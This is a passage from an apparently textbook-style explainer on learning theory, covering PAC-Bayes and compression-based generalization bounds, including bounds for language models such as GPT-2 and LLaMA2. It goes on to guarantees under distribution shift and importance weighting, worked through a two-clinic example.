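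With random labels on CIFAR-10, no model can have a true error rate below 90%, so the sampling gap in the second run is about 90 points. The network, the algorithm and the number of examples are the same as in the first run. A bound that depends only on those things must hold for both runs, so it can't be below about 90 points for either. A useful bound must depend on something that differs between the two runs.

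Nagarajan and Kolter showed in 2019 that a bound can fail even when it covers only the models that training finds on realistic data, instead of the whole class. In one of their constructed examples, each input has a short signal, which determines the label, and a long stretch of random noise. A trained linear classifier learns the signal but also memorises the noise in its training examples. The memorised noise is irrelevant to new inputs, so the classifier is nearly always right on them.

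Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier gets almost all of it wrong because the noise it memorised now points the other way. Uniform convergence requires empirical and true risk to be close for all the models under consideration at once, on any typical sample. This classifier is one of those models, and on the reversed sample its measured error rate is near 100% while its true error rate is near zero. Even the tightest uniform convergence bound is therefore nearly vacuous, although the classifier works. The example shows that narrowing the class of models doesn't always produce a useful bound, though it doesn't show that real networks behave this way.

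### PAC-Bayes bounds

Instead of excluding models, a developer can rank them. The union bound above divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the models, but nothing requires that. Choose a prior $\pi$, a set of weights on the models that add up to 1, before looking at the data, and give model $f$ the share $\pi(f)\,\delta$. The same argument then gives, for all models at once,

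$$R_P(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(f))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 100 equally weighted models and 100 examples, the penalty is 0.195. If the developer instead puts half of the weight on one favourite and splits the rest equally among the other 99, the penalty is 0.136 when the algorithm chooses the favourite and 0.204 when it chooses another model. A poor prior therefore loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

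This matters most when data are scarce. A developer who searches for a good prompt for a language model chooses from a finite set, but 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow $50{,}000^{10}$ prompts. With equal weights and 100 examples, the penalty is 0.75. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) identifies such uninformative priors as one reason bounds for prompts are vacuous on small samples, and proposes more informative ones. A prior that favours fluent sentences would be an example.

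PAC-Bayes bounds go one step further and cover a distribution $\rho$ over models, from which the system draws a model at random for each prediction. David McAllester's version, from 1999, states that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $\rho$,

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}[R_P(f)]\le\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}[\hat R(f)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}\Big[\ln\frac{\rho(f)}{\pi(f)}\Big].$$

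The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $\rho$ has moved from the prior $\pi$. It is small when $\rho$ spreads over a large share of the models that were plausible under $\pi$. The developer may choose $\rho$ after seeing the data, and may even choose the $\rho$ that minimises the bound.

Dziugaite and Roy computed bounds on the error rate of networks trained on a two-class version of MNIST. They hypothesised that ordinary training finds good networks only where many nearby settings of the weights are about as good. They took a trained network, replaced each weight with a bell-shaped distribution around its value, and used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths to make the bound as low as they could. The resulting bounds were between 16% and 22%, for networks with far more parameters than training examples. These were the first non-vacuous bounds of their kind, though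 they apply to the randomised network rather than the original. Held-out data gave bounds of around 3%.

### Compression

A natural prior favours models with short descriptions. Suppose a code assigns each model a string of $L(f)$ bits, and no string is the beginning of another. The weights $2^{-L(f)}$ then add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior, and $\ln(1/\pi(f))$ becomes $L(f)\ln 2$. The bound then depends on the size of the compressed model relative to the number of examples, not on the number of parameters.

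With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, a penalty of 0.5 limits the model to about 4.5 kilobytes, and a penalty of 0.1 limits it to about 180 bytes. A network with a million parameters normally takes up about 4 megabytes.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size, using standard tools to train and compress them. Its bound on the ImageNet error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for guessing among the thousand classes. The paper described its bounds as "far from tight" and estimated that a useful bound on ImageNet would need a network of about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the compressed size it had achieved.

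Lotfi and colleagues compressed their networks much more. They started the weights at a random point and let training change them only along a limited number of random directions, so a short list of numbers describes the whole network. They then rounded each number to one of a few values and encoded the result. Their best MNIST network took up 0.38 kilobytes, and its error bound was 11.6%. The bounds were 58.2% for CIFAR-10 and 93.5% for ImageNet.

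The last two figures are weak guarantees, but the method gives different results for real and random labels, which class-based bounds can't do. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every bound went to 100%. A network that fits random labels has to store them, so its compressed size exceeds that of the training data. Compressed size therefore differs between Zhang's two runs.

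### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further difficulties. The bounds require a loss with an upper limit, but the usual loss, the number of bits the model needs to encode the next token, has none. The bounds also assume independent examples, and tokens in the same text aren't independent. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) capped the loss by mixing a little uniform guessing into every prediction, and counted whole documents as examples. For a compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they proved a bound of 12.12 bits per token. This was the first non-vacuous bound for a language model of this kind, since uniform guessing takes 15.62 bits. The corresponding bound on the rate of wrong next-token predictions was 96.4%.

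The guarantee covered a compressed model that was much worse than the ordinary GPT-2. The compressed model needed 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, against 4.35 for the ordinary one, and it often produced ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits.

There are far more tokens than documents, so a bound based on the number of tokens could cover much larger models. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) derived one in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, using an inequality for sequences in which each item may depend on the earlier ones. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA2 models with 1.2 trillion tokens of text, compressing the models only by rounding each weight to about 2 bits. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the bound was 4.28 bits per token, and at most 47.5% of next-token predictions would be wrong.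 For the model with 70 billion, the figures were 6.39 bits and 58.3%. The larger model fits the text better, but it takes ten times as many bits to describe, and the resulting penalty, about three times as large, outweighs the better fit.

The bound gives no guarantee for contexts the model has never seen, because it holds every training context fixed and treats only the next token as newly drawn. Lotfi and colleagues respond that the next token is usually hard to predict even in a known context, so a model can't get a good bound just by memorising. They also estimated the bounded quantity for several sizes of GPT-2 and found that it correlated almost perfectly with accuracy on other tasks. This makes it a reasonable indicator of quality, but a correlation across a few models from one family doesn't guarantee performance on new text. The restriction matters less in antibody design, another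 of their applications, because biologists start from known sequences and change them at chosen positions.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how such bounds change as models grow. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Their bound accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token, so its largest term shrinks in proportion to the model's bits per training token rather than to the square root of that number. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the bound guarantees that the loss on new data is at most about 1.8 nats higher. The training loss is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and the guaranteed loss of about 3.8 to choosing among about 45. A bound becomes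 vacuous at about 11 nats, which is equivalent to guessing among 50,000 tokens. On the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved as the models got larger.

The best bounds to date come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). Rounding weights always produces a code that grows with the number of weights, however little the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues instead encode the training process. A teacher model trains on real text. At each step, a student model generates candidate batches of text from a known random seed, and a selection rule accepts one so that the accepted batch is distributed like the teacher's output. The student trains on that batch. Anyone with the seed and the list of accepted candidates can rebuild the student exactly. Recording each choice takes about as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small because the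 two models nearly agree throughout training.

For compute-optimal language models, the code is about 1 bit per parameter long. The resulting bounds, for models with up to billions of parameters, are tighter than those from an idealised 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy, and they tighten further as the models grow. Encoding a student this way could take impossibly long, but the bound needs only the length of the code. A more important limitation is that the guarantee covers the student, not the teacher. It also relies on the same token-level theorem, so it is still restricted to training contexts.

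Other approaches give weaker guarantees. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's active internal features rather than its weights. Its bound for GPT-2 is 14.84 bits with 200,000 calibration examples, just below the 15.62 bits for guessing, and is vacuous with 32,000.

### Held-out test sets

A developer can avoid the union bound by keeping some examples out of training. The model is fixed before it is tested on them, so the argument for a single model applies. If the model makes no errors on $n$ test examples, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is the value $p$ for which $(1-p)^n=0.05$. Because $\ln 20$ is about 3, this is close to $3/n$. The limit is about 14% for 20 examples, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases takes about three million trials without a failure, which is a serious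 obstacle in certification.

If the model does make errors, the upper limit is the largest error rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of seeing so few. One error in 20 gives a limit of 22%. If clinic A tests its model on 200 new patients and finds 8 errors, the limit is about 7%, compared with 54% from the VC bound. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, call this limit the binomial tail bound and note that no test-set bound for right-or-wrong predictions is tighter.

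The $3/n$ bound holds only if the test set played no part in choosing the model. If a developer tries 100 models on the test set and keeps one with a perfect score, the finite-class bound applies instead, which gives $7.6/n$.

For neural networks with plenty of data, even the best training-set bounds are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data, according to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026). Some published PAC-Bayes results look much better, but they use part of the training data to choose the prior. Lotfi and colleagues lowered their CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2% to 16.6% this way. They found, however, that almost all of the learning then happened while choosing the prior and that the remaining data served only to check the result, which made theirs effectively a test-set bound.

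A training-set bound may need a prior that is already nearly right to beat a held-out test, even when the sample is very small. Such bounds should help most there, because every example held out is one fewer to learn from. Suppose there are 30 examples. Training on 15 and making no errors on the other 15 gives an upper limit of 18% on the error rate. A tighter form of the PAC-Bayes bound uses all 30 for both training and evaluation, but it adds a term that grows with the logarithm of $n$. With no training errors, it gives a limit below 18% only if the KL divergence between the learned distribution and the prior is below about 0.6 nats. Picking one of two equally weighted models already gives a divergence of about 0.69 nats.

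Foong and colleagues tested this on artificial classification problems with 30 to 60 examples. To give each method its best chance, they used many similar problems to learn the prior, the learning algorithm and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound. The resulting PAC-Bayes guarantees were as tight as those from a common test-set bound, but looser than those from the binomial tail bound. These were simple one-dimensional problems, so the result doesn't settle which bound is tighter on real data. But PAC-Bayes is unlikely to do better with an ordinary prior than it did after this much tuning.

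Training-set bounds remain useful for other purposes. A developer can work out the finite-class or VC bound before collecting any data, to see roughly how many examples would be enough. The bounds also hold for every model at once, so developers can use them to choose between models without wearing out a test set. (In practice the wear may be slight, since Recht and colleagues found little sign of over-tuning on ImageNet after years of reuse.)

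Compression bounds are mainly useful for explaining why learning works. A test score shows that a network does well on new cases, but not why. The bounds link that success to a measurable property of the model, and the link has held up in several experiments, including the one with shuffled labels. In another, Qiu and colleagues trained models repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Their bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, because the code grew faster than the training loss fell. This matches the gradual overfitting that repeated data causes.

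A model that fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that a model that compresses badly will fail to. Their bounds for images were better for small networks, although larger networks tend to do better in practice. For language models, later codes compressed better and so gave larger models the better bounds. A vacuous bound is therefore not evidence that a model will do badly, since it may mean only that nobody has yet found a short description of the model.

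## What can be proved when deployment data differ from training data?

A guarantee about the sampling gap does little for clinic B, because most of its excess error comes from the shift gap. To bound the shift gap, a developer must assume some connection between $Q$ and $P$, since otherwise the two populations could have opposite labels for every patient. Learning theorists have proposed several such assumptions, which differ in how tight a bound they give and how fully a developer can check them before deployment.

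### Total variation distance

The simplest bound holds for every model and every loss between 0 and 1:

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event, where an event can involve both inputs and labels. To prove the bound, write $z$ for an input–label pair and $\ell(z)$ for the model's loss on it, and let $A$ be the set of pairs that are more likely under $Q$ than under $P$. Moving from $P$ to $Q$ can add to the expected loss only through pairs in $A$, and each has a loss of at most 1, so

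$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\sum_z\big(Q(z)-P(z)\big)\,\ell(z)\le\sum_{z\in A}\big(Q(z)-P(z)\big)=Q(A)-P(A)=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

(For continuous measurements, integrals replace the sums.)

Suppose that patients of the same age group are alike at the two clinics. Old patients make up 10% of patients at A and 50% at B, so the distance is 0.4, and the bound on the error rate at B is 3.8% + 40% = 43.8%. The true error rate at B is 11%, a rise of only 7.2 points. The bound is loose because it must also hold for a model that is wrong on every old patient and right on every young one, whose error rate would rise by the full 40 points, from 10% to 50%.

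A ratio gives a better bound here. No kind of patient is more than five times as common at B as at A, so the error rate at B is at most five times 3.8%, or 19%. (Importance weighting, a way of correcting the training data, uses the same ratio.) If A had no old patients, the ratio would be infinite and would give no bound, but the total variation bound would still hold.

The distance also covers changes in the labelling rule. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) splits it into a part for the inputs and a part for the rule. If B's doctors would diagnose 5% of A's patients differently, the bound would rise by 5 points, to 48.8%.

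### A divergence measured through the model class

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) object that total variation distance counts every difference between the populations, including differences that have no effect on any model being considered. They also object that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Two samples of a continuous measurement share no values, so the event "this value occurs in the first sample" has frequency 1 in the first sample and 0 in the second, even if both came from the same population.

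They replace it with a divergence that looks only at where two models from the class $\mathcal F$ disagree:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal F}\big|P[f(x)\ne f'(x)]-Q[f(x)\ne f'(x)]\big|.$$

This is never larger than the total variation distance. (Their own definition is twice as large, and their bound then halves it.) For right-or-wrong predictions and every $f$ in the class,

$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal F}\big[R_P(g)+R_Q(g)\big].$$

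The number $\lambda$ is the joint error of the best single model, meaning its error rate under $P$ plus its error rate under $Q$.

The proof compares $f$ with that best model, $g^*$. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $g^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $R_Q(f)\le R_Q(g^*)+Q[f\ne g^*]$. The definition of the divergence gives $Q[f\ne g^*]\le P[f\ne g^*]+d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)$. If $f$ and $g^*$ disagree on a case, at least one is wrong, so $P[f\ne g^*]\le R_P(f)+R_P(g^*)$. Adding the three inequalities gives the bound.

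How much this improves on total variation depends on the class of models. If the class contains two models that agree on all young patients and disagree on all old ones, the divergence between the clinics is 0.4, as before, and $\lambda$ is added to it. If instead every model in the class uses only one blood value, and this value has the same distribution in young and old patients, then any two models disagree equally often at both clinics, so the divergence is zero.

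The shift gap still remains, because B's patients are older and the models don't use age as an input, so the same blood value now means different things at the two clinics. If no other rule in the class does better across the two clinics, $\lambda$ is 3.8% + 11% = 14.8%, and the bound is 18.6%. Leaving out age has turned a covariate shift into a concept shift, which raises the third term of the bound instead of the second.

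The same thing can happen in domain-adversarial training, a popular way of training neural networks for new populations. One part of the network learns features for the task, while another is trained to predict which population each input came from. Training favours features that make this prediction difficult. This can reduce the divergence, but it can also discard information that the label depends on and so increase $\lambda$. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a counterexample in which the features look alike in both populations and the error under $P$ is small, yet the model fails under $Q$.

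### Estimating the terms

The divergence does not depend on true labels, so a developer can estimate it using unlabelled inputs from both populations. The developer pools the inputs, tags each with its origin, and looks for the pair of models whose disagreements best predict the tag. The estimated divergence is 0 if the best pair predicts the tag correctly half the time, 0.6 if it does so 80% of the time, and 1 if it is always correct.

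To allow for sampling error in the estimated divergence, Ben-David and colleagues' formula adds about 0.30 to the bound for weighted sums of 10 measurements with 10,000 inputs from each population, and about 0.04 with a million. Finding the best pair of classifiers is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice developers train an ordinary classifier to tell the populations apart. That classifier may miss a difference that a better one would find, which would make the estimated divergence too low.

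Estimating $\lambda$ generally requires labels from $Q$, because $\lambda$ includes an error rate under $Q$. But a developer who has such labels has less need for the three-term bound. If B labels 200 of its own patients and the model gets 22 of them wrong, the held-out test bound puts the model's error rate at B below about 15% with 95% confidence, without any assumption about A. The three-term bound is more useful for diagnosing a failure. A large divergence means that the old data may not cover the new cases, while a large $\lambda$ means that no model in the class suits both populations.

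A few labels from $Q$ can also improve training. Ben-David and colleagues study models that minimise a weighted average of the two empirical risks, with weight $\alpha$ on $Q$ and $1-\alpha$ on $P$. The weighted risk differs from the risk under $Q$ by at most $(1-\alpha)(d_{\mathcal F}+\lambda)$. Raising $\alpha$ reduces this bias but makes the result depend more on a small, noisy sample. The best $\alpha$ therefore depends on the divergence and both sample sizes. In their experiments on classifying reviews as positive or negative, intermediate weights worked better than training on either source alone.

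### Two targets that look the same

Unsupervised domain adaptation uses labelled data from one population and unlabelled inputs from another. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that no algorithm for this task can do without either a small divergence or a small $\lambda$, even under covariate shift, where the labelling rule stays the same.

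A simplified version of their construction shows why $\lambda$ has to be small. Let a blood value be a whole number from 1 to 100, and let the models be threshold rules that call a patient ill when the value exceeds some number. The machine at the training hospital happens to report only odd values, all equally often, and every patient there is healthy. The machine at the new hospital reports only even values. There are two possible worlds:

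- In the first world, every patient with an even value is healthy.
- In the second world, every patient with an even value is ill.

In both worlds, the learner sees the same data: healthy patients with odd values and unlabelled patients with even values. Any model that is right about a given even value in one world is wrong about it in the other, so its error rates under $Q$ in the two worlds add up to 100%. It is therefore wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, nor does reweighting the old data.

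Covariate shift holds in both worlds because, in each, the same rule labels values at both hospitals. The divergence is only 1/50, or 0.02, because two threshold rules disagree on a run of consecutive values, and the numbers of odd and even values in such a run differ by at most one. Of the bound's three terms, only $\lambda$ differs between the worlds. It is 0 in the first and 0.98 in the second, where no threshold can separate odd from even. For the model that classifies everyone as healthy, the bound is 2% in the first world, where the true error rate is 0%, and 100% in the second, where the true error rate is also 100%.

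The divergence has to be small because, as Zhao described, the new population can contain inputs that the old one never produces. Suppose the training hospital has only patients with values from 1 to 90, all healthy, and the new hospital has only patients with values from 91 to 100, either all healthy or all ill. In both cases $\lambda$ is 0, since a threshold of 100 fits both hospitals if the new patients are healthy and a threshold of 90 fits both if they are ill, but the divergence is 1.

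The split between odd and even values is artificial, but the problem remains if each hospital occasionally reports the other's values, so long as this is too rare to show up in the sample. Assuming covariate shift helps a learner only where the same input occurs in both samples, and a detailed patient record hardly ever occurs twice. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under much stronger assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also found settings where most of these examples can be unlabelled examples from $Q$, which are often cheap to collect, and the learner needs only the usual number of labelled examples for the class.

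### Testable learning with distribution shift

The failure on values from 91 to 100 is at least visible in advance, because the unlabelled inputs show that the new patients are unlike the old ones. A learner could refuse to give a guarantee in such cases. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a learner that receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and then either rejects or accepts and returns a model. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

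- Soundness: if it accepts, the model's error rate under $Q$ is at most $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, it accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner could meet the definition by always rejecting. In the basic version, the same unknown rule, drawn from the class, determines the labels in both populations. The inputs under $P$ follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, while those under $Q$ can be anything.

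One method is to find all the models that fit the training data and measure the share of new inputs on which they disagree. The true rule is among them, so if they disagree on at most 2% of the new population, each of them has an error rate of at most 2% there. In the example with values up to 90, every threshold from 90 upwards fits the training data. These thresholds disagree about all the new patients, so the learner rejects.

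With odd and even values, only the thresholds 99 and 100 fit a complete set of training values. They disagree about a single even value, so the learner accepts and certifies an error rate of at most 2%. But if the patients with even values are ill, the model is wrong every time. No threshold rule then labels the patients of both hospitals correctly, so the basic assumption is false, and the learner can't detect this from the unlabelled data. When the assumption holds only approximately, Klivans and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant multiple of $\lambda$, plus $\varepsilon$. They prove that no learner can avoid this kind of dependence on $\lambda$.

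Testing whether the two input distributions are equal can take a number of samples exponential in the number of measurements, even in simple cases. All known algorithms for computing the divergence also take exponential time, even for rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Counting disagreements is efficient if that threshold is fixed at zero and the training inputs are Gaussian, but not for thresholds in general.

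For general thresholds, Klivans and colleagues add a second test based on moments, which are the averages of the measurements, their squares, their products and so on. The learner rejects if the low-order moments under $Q$ differ noticeably from those under $P$. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments, and a close fit under $P$ remains close under $Q$. This works for any rule that has low-degree polynomials close above and below it. With both tests, the running time is about $k^{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for $k$ measurements, which is manageable unless $\varepsilon$ is very small.

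Certification can take much more computing time than learning. For monotone rules, where raising a measurement never turns a positive prediction into a negative one, known learning algorithms take time exponential in about $\sqrt k$, but any testable learner takes time exponential in $k$. A rejection is only weak evidence that a model will do badly, since the definition allows the learner to reject after any change in the inputs. Clinic B's model could be rejected even if all the new patients were young and its error rate fell to 2%.

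A less drastic approach, called PQ learning, is to reject individual patients rather than the whole population. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that the two tasks are computationally equivalent when the training inputs can have any distribution, even though rejecting individuals sounds harder. A learner that rejects a population must have detected some difference between it and the training data. The paper's method repeatedly uses this slight ability to tell the populations apart to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects patients only in regions where inputs from $Q$ are far more common than inputs from $P$.

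The equivalence also shows that the assumption about training inputs is hard to drop. Even for weighted-sum rules, an efficient learner that didn't need this assumption would also solve a long-standing problem in learning theory: learning logical formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or". Klivans and colleagues found one way to avoid this difficulty by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the new population. A clinic could do this only if its experts could reliably label made-up patient records.

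### Multiaccuracy as the benchmark

When no model in the class is perfect, these guarantees are poor even if nothing has shifted. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are the same and the best model is wrong 10% of the time. Then $\lambda$ is 20%, because it counts that error once for each population. Adding the model's own error on the training population brings the three-term bound to 30%. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) lowers this bound to 20%.

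The new benchmark, the shift multiaccuracy error, compares a model $h$ with every candidate $g$ in the class:

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\big(Q[h(x)\ne g(x)]-R_P(g)\big).$$

It is small if $h$ disagrees with each candidate on the new inputs no more often than that candidate is wrong on the old population. Estimating it takes labels only from $P$. Applying the definition to the best joint model $g^*$ gives

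$$R_Q(h)\le R_Q(g^*)+Q[h\ne g^*]\le R_Q(g^*)+R_P(g^*)+\mathrm{SMAE}(h)=\lambda+\mathrm{SMAE}(h).$$

Without shift, the benchmark reduces to multiaccuracy, a notion from algorithmic fairness research. A model can score well by imitating the labels, including their noise. If 10% of the labels are random mistakes, a model that flips the correct answer 10% of the time disagrees with every candidate as often as the labels do, so its multiaccuracy error is zero and its bound is 20%. Its actual error rate is 18%, against 10% for the best model. The improvement is therefore in what can be proved, and the model itself may do worse without shift. However, Stavropoulos points out that a known reduction turns an efficient method for finding multiaccurate models into one for finding a model nearly as good as the best in the class. The new definition of testable learning therefore includes ordinary learning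 as a special case, which nobody had shown for the old definition.

Stavropoulos also proves that the benchmark equals the largest amount by which $R_Q(h)$ can exceed $\lambda$ over all possible labellings of the new inputs, so no smaller number computed from the same data could replace it. In the odd-and-even example, the model that classifies everyone as healthy has a shift multiaccuracy error of only 0.02, and the bound still depends almost entirely on $\lambda$, which is unknown without labels from $Q$.

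The number of examples needed to certify a model depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class. If $m$ examples reduce that complexity to about the permitted error $\varepsilon$, then $m$ times some power of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough, and roughly $\sqrt m$ are necessary. Computing time is a more serious limit. For weighted-sum rules with Gaussian training inputs, Stavropoulos proves a lower bound on the computing time of methods that work from averages over the data, as gradient descent does. The bound is about $k^{c/\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$, so halving the permitted error squares it.

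### Environments that switch between regimes

All of these results treat $Q$ as fixed. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, considers an environment that alternates between a calm regime and a crisis regime, with fixed probabilities of switching from one day to the next. Let $R_0$ and $R_1$ be the model's risks in the two regimes, $\pi$ the share of crisis in the training distribution and $q$ its share in the future. Then

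$$R_{\text{future}}-R_{\text{training}}=(q-\pi)(R_1-R_0).$$

This is the same calculation as for the two clinics, with old patients in place of the crisis: (0.5 − 0.1) × (20% − 2%) = 7.2 points. Poudel turns it into a bound for every model in a class by replacing $R_1-R_0$ with the divergence between the regimes plus their $\lambda$. If the training data contain no crisis, collecting more calm days cannot remove a worst-case penalty proportional to $q$ times the divergence, because two opposite kinds of crisis would fit the same calm data.

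Long regimes also make a sample less informative than its size suggests, because neighbouring days are not independent. Suppose a crisis has a 1% chance of starting after any calm day and a 4% chance of ending after any crisis day. Under Poudel's bound, 2,000 trading days (about eight years) then count as only about 10 independent observations.

Poudel tested the penalty on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. He trained models on eight years of data to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day, then evaluated them on the following two years. When computed with the actual crisis share in the test years, the penalty had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of the shift gap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Poudel computed the gap from the identity above, so both quantities contain the factor $|q-\pi|$. When computed from the training years alone, the penalty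 had a correlation of 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, so the formula can help explain a failure afterwards but did not predict failures in this test.

### Which assumptions can be checked

Each guarantee replaces the assumption that training and deployment data have the same distribution with a different assumption. A developer who has a fair sample of unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution $Q$ can check much of what is assumed about the inputs, but not what is assumed about the labels or future data.

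| Guarantee | What data can check before deployment | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | The shares of a few broad groups, such as age groups | That the full distance is small, including any change in the labelling rule |
| Divergence plus $\lambda$ | The divergence, if the search for differences is thorough | That one model in the class does well in both populations |
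| Testable learning | Whether the new inputs pass the test and, with a further test, whether the training inputs have the assumed distribution | That one rule in the class labels both populations, at least approximately |
| Shift multiaccuracy | The shift multiaccuracy error | That $\lambda$ is small |
| Regime switching | How the regimes differed in the past, if both occurred | That the same regimes will return, and how common each will be |

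## Can reweighting the training data correct its bias?

Reweighting can correct a biased training set if the developer knows how it differs from the deployment population, if every kind of case met in use also occurs in the training data, and if the labelling rule is the same in both. For example, if the training data come from clinic A, which has too few old patients to represent clinic B, the developer can count each old patient several times, though this makes the estimate noisier. If any of the three conditions fails, most of the bias can remain.

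### Importance weighting

Write $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for the probability of input $x$ in training and in deployment. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. Let $\bar\ell(x)$ be the model's expected loss on cases with input $x$. Then the weighted risk under $P$ is

$$\mathbb E_P[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\bar\ell(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\bar\ell(x)=R_Q(f).$$

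The last step needs covariate shift, because $\bar\ell(x)$ has to be the same in both populations. The cancellation needs $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$.

At the two clinics, a young patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and an old one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted error rate is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which is B's true error rate. If A had only young patients, each would get a weight of 0.5 and the weighted error rate would be 1%, because the sum would leave out the old patients, who make up half of B's patients.

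For a single variable such as age group, the developer can read the weights off the two populations' shares. For detailed records, the weights can come from a classifier that tells the two populations apart, like the one used to estimate the divergence, trained on equal numbers of inputs from each. If it gives an old patient a 5/6 chance of coming from B, the odds are 5 to 1 and the weight is 5. Any error in the classifier becomes an error in the weights. (Weighted conformal prediction uses the same ratio to correct prediction sets.)

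### Effective sample size

Large weights make an estimate depend on few examples. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2},$$

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. A's 180 young and 20 old patients have weights that add up to 200 and squared weights that add up to about 556, so the 200 patients are worth 72.

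Even 72 is too high for testing this model, because its mistakes are mostly on the old patients, who carry the large weights. The weighted error rate on a new sample of 180 young and 20 old patients would typically be off by about 4.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 48 patients from B would give an equally accurate estimate.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, turned this into a guarantee. For one fixed model, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

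$$R_Q(f)\le\hat R_w(f)+\frac{2M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},\qquad d_2=\mathbb E_P[w(x)^2].$$

Here $\hat R_w$ is the weighted empirical risk and $M$ is the largest weight. For the clinics, $M$ is 5 and $d_2$ is 2.78, so the last term is the same as for 200/2.78 = 72 unweighted examples. At 95% confidence, the two penalty terms add up to 0.34, compared with 0.18 for 200 patients drawn from B itself. A better proof could not remove the dependence on $d_2$. If the class includes a model that is always wrong, then with at least some fixed probability the weighted estimate for some model is off by at least $\sqrt{(d_2-1)/4n}$, which is 4.7 points here.

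The second condition can hold without helping in practice. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve centred on zero in both populations, with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 10 in deployment. The training distribution gives some probability to every value, but a sample contains very few extreme ones. Cortes and colleagues show that the weight on the most extreme value grows almost in proportion to the sample size, so the choice of model depends on a handful of examples. In a similar problem in two dimensions, weighted training still had an error rate near 50% with 5,000 examples when the training data were 0.3 times as spread out as the deployment data. When they were 0.75 times as spread out, it learned fairly quickly. The results differ because $d_2$ is finite only if the training spread is more than about 0.71 times the deployment spread. When $d_2$ is finite, a guarantee holds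 even if the weights have no upper limit, though the penalty shrinks like $n^{-3/8}$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$.

Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which reduces noise but adds some bias. In the same experiment, capping the top 1% of weights made the results worse. Grouping examples with similar weights into bands and giving each example its band's average weight worked better than using the exact weights.

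### Label shift

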